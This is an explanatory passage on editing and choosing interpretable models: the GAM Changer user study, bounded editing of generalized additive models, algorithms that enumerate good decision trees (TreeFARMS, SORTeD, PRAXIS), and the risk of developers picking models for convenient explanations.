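Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, recruited through the online issue board of InterpretML, Microsoft's open-source package for training explainable boosting machines. All seven already built GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each had an eight-minute tutorial and then edited a model that predicts whether an applicant to LendingClub, an online lender, will repay a loan. The sessions lasted about an hour, and participants received a list of suggested edits.

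On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the tool 6.14 on average for being easy to use, 5.86 for being easy to understand and 7.00 for being enjoyable. They were likely to enjoy it because they spent time on the issue board of a GAM package and volunteered to try a GAM editor, so their ratings are weak evidence of how other people would rate it. The ratings do suggest that experienced users can learn the tool in minutes.

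The participants' disagreement over one curve is more informative. The score for repaying a loan rises as an applicant's debt goes from 0% to 3% of income, stays level until 8%, and then falls. The task list suggested raising the score at the low end. But five participants thought the original shape made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. They still did different things with it:

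- One raised the score because he or she wanted the curve to run in one direction, and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience.
- One raised it so as not to "punish people with no debt".
- One was uncomfortable with raising it and would have asked finance experts first.
- One kept the rise but smoothed out small bumps, which he or she put down to overfitting.

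So people with similar training, looking at the same curve and the same suggestion, would have produced different models. The study did not measure which of these models would predict best. One participant said that smoothing curves and making them monotone had improved accuracy in deployment at work, but this was from memory and about other models.

The study also didn't involve domain experts who don't know machine learning, the group that matters most to Rudin's argument. The two medical cases don't show such experts using the tool either. The physician who edited the sepsis model had also trained it, and a machine learning researcher operated the tool in the pneumonia case.

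### Harmful edits

One participant worried, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues concede that neither the feedback nor the edit history can stop a user from overfitting the model, introducing a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. They call for guidelines and for research on auditing edits.

They also point out that data scientists already change their models in less visible ways. One participant used a program that smoothed curves automatically. Another trained several models and kept those that were accurate and had the expected trends. A third dropped features whose curves looked wrong, which Caruana warns against. Two participants in finance had to remove strange patterns because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and an explanation based on such a pattern may make no sense to the applicant.

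Unlike these methods, GAM Changer leaves a record of edits, which one participant thought would help in writing documentation for auditors. But the record contains only what an editor did and the reason she gave, so a lender who wanted to favor certain applicants could hide that motive by writing down a respectable reason. A stricter safeguard is to let people edit only within the Rashomon set, as in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023).

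### Editing tools since 2022

InterpretML now has its own editing functions. According to its *Releases*, in May 2023 the developers added a function that makes a curve monotone after training, and that August they added functions that remove or rescale parts of a model. In March 2024 they also let users require monotone curves during training, though they still recommended making the change afterwards. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* shows that making the age curve monotone after training takes one line of code. That is convenient for a data scientist, but a physician who can't program would still need GAM Changer or a colleague's help.

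GAM Changer has had less attention. As of April 2025, its code had last been changed in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *interpretml/gam-changer issues and pull requests* lists unresolved complaints that the tool fails on some InterpretML models, including those with monotone features. Another user found the accuracy panel empty, which would leave someone editing a model without one of the main safeguards.

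Some people were still using the tool in December 2024. HenrikSmith (2024), in *How to perform global explanation on an EBM*, asked InterpretML's developers about an error that appeared after he had changed a model's bins. Paul Koch, one of the developers, suggested deleting the error bars, which he said no longer fairly represent the original data once someone has modified the graphs. An edited curve partly reflects a person's opinion, and the original error bars don't measure how uncertain that opinion is.

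Language models can do some of the search for flaws. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had language models examine GAMs one graph at a time, using their general knowledge to find surprising patterns, propose reasons for them and suggest repairs. Nori, Nunnally and Caruana co-wrote both this paper and GAM Changer. A follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, introduced TalkToEBM, an open-source program that connects a language model to a GAM.

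This could save a great deal of work on large models. The 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues included a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 graphs, more than any physician would check by hand. But like a physician, a language model that looks for conflicts with medical knowledge can flag a score with the wrong sign and will probably miss one that good treatment has made too small.

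## Choosing among many good models

An expert who dislikes a model can choose a different one instead of editing it, if an algorithm can find every model that fits the data about as well. Researchers have listed these models most completely for small decision trees, because a few yes-or-no questions can be arranged in only a finite number of ways.

### How TreeFARMS finds every good tree

That finite number is still enormous. With ten yes-or-no features and up to four levels of questions, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees. TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, finds the good ones without examining all the rest. It gives each tree $t$ the score

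$$\text{Obj}(t) = \text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

A leaf is an endpoint where the tree makes its prediction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. Suppose the best tree for a dataset misclassifies 31% of people and has four leaves, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Its score is $0.31 + 4 \times 0.01 = 0.35$, so a 5% margin includes every tree that scores 0.3675 or less. A four-leaf tree within that margin could misclassify up to 32.75% of people, 1.75 percentage points more than the best tree.

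TreeFARMS builds trees one question at a time and calculates the best score each unfinished tree could reach, assuming its unfinished leaves will make no mistakes. Suppose an unfinished tree has five leaves, and the finished ones already misclassify 33% of the people in the data. Its score can't fall below 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, so the algorithm discards it along with every larger tree that could grow from it. The bound is tighter when some people have identical features but different outcomes, because no tree can classify all of them correctly.

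On a small test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees good enough to belong to the set. As an alternative, Xin and colleagues trained ordinary trees many times on random parts of the data, but this produced about 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were not good enough.

A complete set can also help when an expert finds bad records, because she may be able to search it for the new best tree instead of running the algorithm again. Xin and colleagues prove that if she removes a share $r$ of the records, the best tree for the remaining data is in the original set as long as the margin was at least $2r/\text{Obj}$, where Obj is the best score on the full data. In the example above, removing 1% of the records requires a margin of at least 0.02/0.35, or 5.7%.

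### Searching the trees with TimberTrek

TimberTrek displays the trees as a set of concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the possible first splits, and each ring outwards shows the next split. A segment is wider when more trees follow its path. Clicking on a segment leaves only the trees that begin with that path. Users can also filter the trees by accuracy, height, the features they use and the smallest number of people in any leaf. They can open several trees side by side, bookmark the ones they like and write down why.

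Wang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on the COMPAS reoffending data, which the news organization ProPublica compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida. An imaginary data scientist called Mei loads the 1,365 trees within 5% of the best score and sees that more than half of them begin with a question about prior crimes. She searches for trees that don't use prior crimes and finds none. Then she searches for trees that use neither age nor sex, finds 33, and picks one simple enough to memorize.

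This scenario is hypothetical, though its data are real. A second scenario, in which a developer chooses among 911 trees for a car insurer, is also hypothetical. Both scenarios show what the software can do, but they don't test how well a real user would choose.

The search shows that a tree can come within 5% of the best score without using age or sex, but that doesn't make the tree fair. Older defendants have had more time to collect prior convictions, and police may arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct, so a question about prior crimes can carry some of the information about age or sex that Mei left out. To check whether the tree is fair, she would have to compare its mistakes across groups. One common measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of actual reoffenders that the model identifies in each group.

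### An ellipsoid of additive models

No algorithm can list all the good GAMs, because the score for a bin can take any value and the smallest change makes a new model. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong and colleagues describe the shape of the whole set instead. Once the bins are fixed, the loss is shaped like a bowl, with the best model at the bottom. The models whose loss stays below a chosen limit fill a region around that point, and the region is roughly an ellipsoid, meaning a stretched sphere. A model with scores $\omega$ lies inside the ellipsoid if

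$$(\omega-\omega_c)^T Q\,(\omega-\omega_c) \le 1$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the centre and $Q$ is a matrix that describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The algorithm starts with the curvature of the loss at the best model, then adjusts the ellipsoid to be as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it within the true set. The procedure took between 12 seconds and about seven minutes on four datasets, and afterwards the program can check an edit in a fraction of a second.

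Take a feature with two bins whose scores at the centre are 0.2 and 0.6, and let $Q$ have 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test is then

$$100(\omega_1-0.2)^2 + 4(\omega_2-0.6)^2 \le 1$$

An expert who wants to level the curve might move both scores to 0.4. That gives 4 + 0.16 = 4.16, which is over the limit, so the program rejects the edit. If she leaves the first score alone and lowers the second to 0.2, the result is 0.64, which is within the limit. This edit moves the second score twice as far as the first edit did, but it is allowed because the loss rises much more slowly when the second score changes than when the first does.

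When an edit fails the test, the program searches for the allowed model closest to the expert's request. Here, that model's scores for the two bins are about 0.29 and 0.41. The second score moves almost as far as she wanted, the first moves less than halfway, and a step remains between them.

Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of compromise in a model that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. The curve for blood pressure had an odd jump at about 60. They first required the curve to fall steadily, and the program found a suitable model in 0.04 seconds. They then tried two specific ways to flatten the jump. The researchers had limited the set to models within 1% of the best loss, and both changes took the model outside it. Each time, the nearest allowed model still had a small jump.

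The nearest model can bring back a fault that the expert wanted to remove. In another test, Zhong and colleagues drew a curve for body mass index that only rose. They report that the curve in the nearest allowed model did not necessarily keep rising, because it tended to follow the original curve. An expert who cares more about a curve's direction than its exact height should therefore specify that direction as a requirement.

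### Free and bounded editing

With GAM Changer, an expert can redraw a curve however she likes. Zhong and colleagues suggest combining it with their method, because GAM Changer alone offers "no guarantee that the resulting model still performs well". Their method limits how much worse the model can fit the training data, but it may also change the scores of features the expert didn't touch. Although those changes were small in the diabetes model, she would have to look at every curve again, which she doesn't have to do with GAM Changer alone.

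The limit also barely constrains a curve where data are scarce. Zhong and colleagues examined a model of deaths in intensive care, built from the MIMIC-II records of 24,508 patients. The curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, had a deep dip at about 330. They drew 10,000 models at random from the ellipsoid and found a drop at the same place in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the curve jumped up instead. The bin at that point contained 0.012% of the data, or about three patients, so the loss hardly changed whichever way the curve went.

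The two-bin example shows why. An entry of 4 in $Q$ lets the second score move by $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ in either direction. If that bin held a hundredth as many people, the entry would be about 0.04 and the score could move by 5, enough to multiply a patient's odds of dying by almost 150. An expert could make nearly any edit there, sensible or not, and still pass the test.

In the pneumonia model, the limit would therefore barely restrict edits to the score for the very few patients over 100. It would restrict edits to the score for a common illness much more, even if good treatment had made that illness look safer than it is. Bounded editing stops an expert from contradicting plentiful data, whether or not the data are right. It suits an expert who trusts the records and only wants a tidier curve, but not one who knows the records are misleading, as they are for asthma.

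### Faster searches

TreeFARMS returns its trees in no particular order, and the user has to choose the margin in advance. A margin that is slightly too wide can produce an unmanageable number of trees. On the COMPAS data, a margin of 15% and a penalty of 0.005 per leaf give about $10^{12}$ trees.

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, solve this problem by producing the best trees first. For each question, their algorithm keeps a sorted list of subtrees for the people who answer yes and another for those who answer no. The best tree joins the top subtrees from both lists, and the next best comes from moving one place down one of the lists. If one list starts with scores of 0.10 and 0.40 and the other with 0.10 and 0.32, the first three trees score 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. A user can stop at any point and keep the best trees found so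 far. In their tests, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

PRAXIS, which Rudin co-wrote, is faster still but may miss some trees. TreeFARMS drops a question only if even the best conceivable tree below it would be too poor. PRAXIS quickly builds a reasonable tree below the question and drops the question if that tree is too poor, so it sometimes drops a question that could have led to a good enough tree. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) compares the three algorithms using trees with up to five levels and a margin of 3%. A dash means the algorithm ran out of memory or did not finish within 90 hours.

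| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 minutes |

SORTeD's advantage over TreeFARMS is greatest when there are many features. SORTeD was slightly slower than TreeFARMS on the diabetes data, which have many records but few features.

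Wherever Heile and colleagues could check PRAXIS against a complete set, it found more than 98% of the trees on average, and often all of them. That is enough for someone who wants a good tree to use. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to show that no good tree of a certain kind exists, like Mei when she searched for trees that don't use prior crimes. PRAXIS could have missed a tree of that kind, and only an exact algorithm can rule that out.

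### Different drawings of the same tree

A set of trees offers less choice than its size suggests. Suppose one tree checks whether a defendant has more than three prior crimes and, if so, whether he is under 25, and predicts reoffending only if both are true. Another tree makes the same checks in the opposite order. The two trees look different, but they make the same prediction for everyone and have the same score.

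*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method for finding such duplicates in the sets TreeFARMS produces, including the one for COMPAS. It also shows that the features that matter most can be very different in two trees with identical predictions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) notes that duplicates can make up a fairly significant share of a set, and identifies a possible flaw in the earlier detection method. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) proposes keeping only the simplest tree from each group of duplicates.

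Duplicates weaken one of Mei's conclusions. She took prior crimes to be the most important feature partly because more than half of the trees split on it first, but the order of the splits can depend only on how a tree is drawn. Her finding that every tree uses prior crimes somewhere is safer, because any tree that made the same predictions without that feature, and with no more leaves, would score at least as well and so would also be in the set.

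### How people choose

Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if the software organizes them well, whereas Arslan and colleagues consider sets of more than a million trees impractical to analyze. Neither team tested its claim on users. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study of TimberTrek either, but they suggest that other researchers could use the tool to learn how people choose between equally accurate models.

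The closest thing to such a study is a small evaluation in Jin's *VAR* (2025), which introduces a tool that plots many trees at once as colored dots or a heatmap. Five experts in computing, visualization and data analysis compared models first with their usual numerical methods and then with VAR. They liked it, and one said that the colors saved considerable time. But Jin did not measure whether they chose better models, and none of the five worked in lending or criminal justice, the fields that the example data came from. A larger study with about 20 users was still being planned.

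In Jin's examples, some trees that scored well on the FICO training data did much worse on the test data. A tree belongs to the set because of its training score, so an expert should check her favorites on new cases before choosing one. This matters more as the set grows, because if she picks the fairest of a million trees, part of its apparent fairness will probably be luck.

### Picking a convenient model

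A wide choice of models also helps a developer who has something to hide. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) studies "x-hacking", which means choosing a model for its explanation rather than its accuracy. In the paper's example, one model rejects a loan mainly because of the applicant's income and an equally accurate one mainly because of credit history, so a lender could use whichever is easier to defend.

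They measure the risk by finding the feature that ranks among the top few in the largest share of the good models, then subtracting that share from one. If the share is 40%, the risk score is 0.6. They applied this to two programs that train many models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. With a narrow margin, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero for most datasets, while H2O's were markedly higher. The models were mostly large ones, such as boosted trees and neural networks, so the results don't show how high the risk is for sparse trees.

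The measure is also too lenient. A score of zero means only that the models agree on one feature, which doesn't rule out manipulation, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it does. All 1,365 COMPAS trees use prior crimes, and if that feature always ranked near the top, the score would be zero. A developer could still choose between trees that use age and trees that don't.

Long before TreeFARMS existed, developers could train models until one suited them and never mention the others. A complete set of good trees makes this easier to catch. If a company says it had to use age to get an accurate model, an auditor with the same data can search the set for an accurate tree that doesn't use age. Rudin and colleagues argue that anyone with the full set can also check whether a fairer model of similar accuracy exists. These checks require that the auditor has the data, which companies may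 refuse to share, and that someone chose the margin before seeing which trees it let in.

Even an honest choice between models can be arbitrary for the person it affects. Two trees with the same overall accuracy may give different predictions for the same defendant, whose bail could then depend on which tree Mei found easier to memorize. Rudin and colleagues suggest calculating the highest and lowest predictions that any good model would give for a case. A court could use that range to identify defendants whose outcome depends on the choice of model, and leave those cases to a judge.
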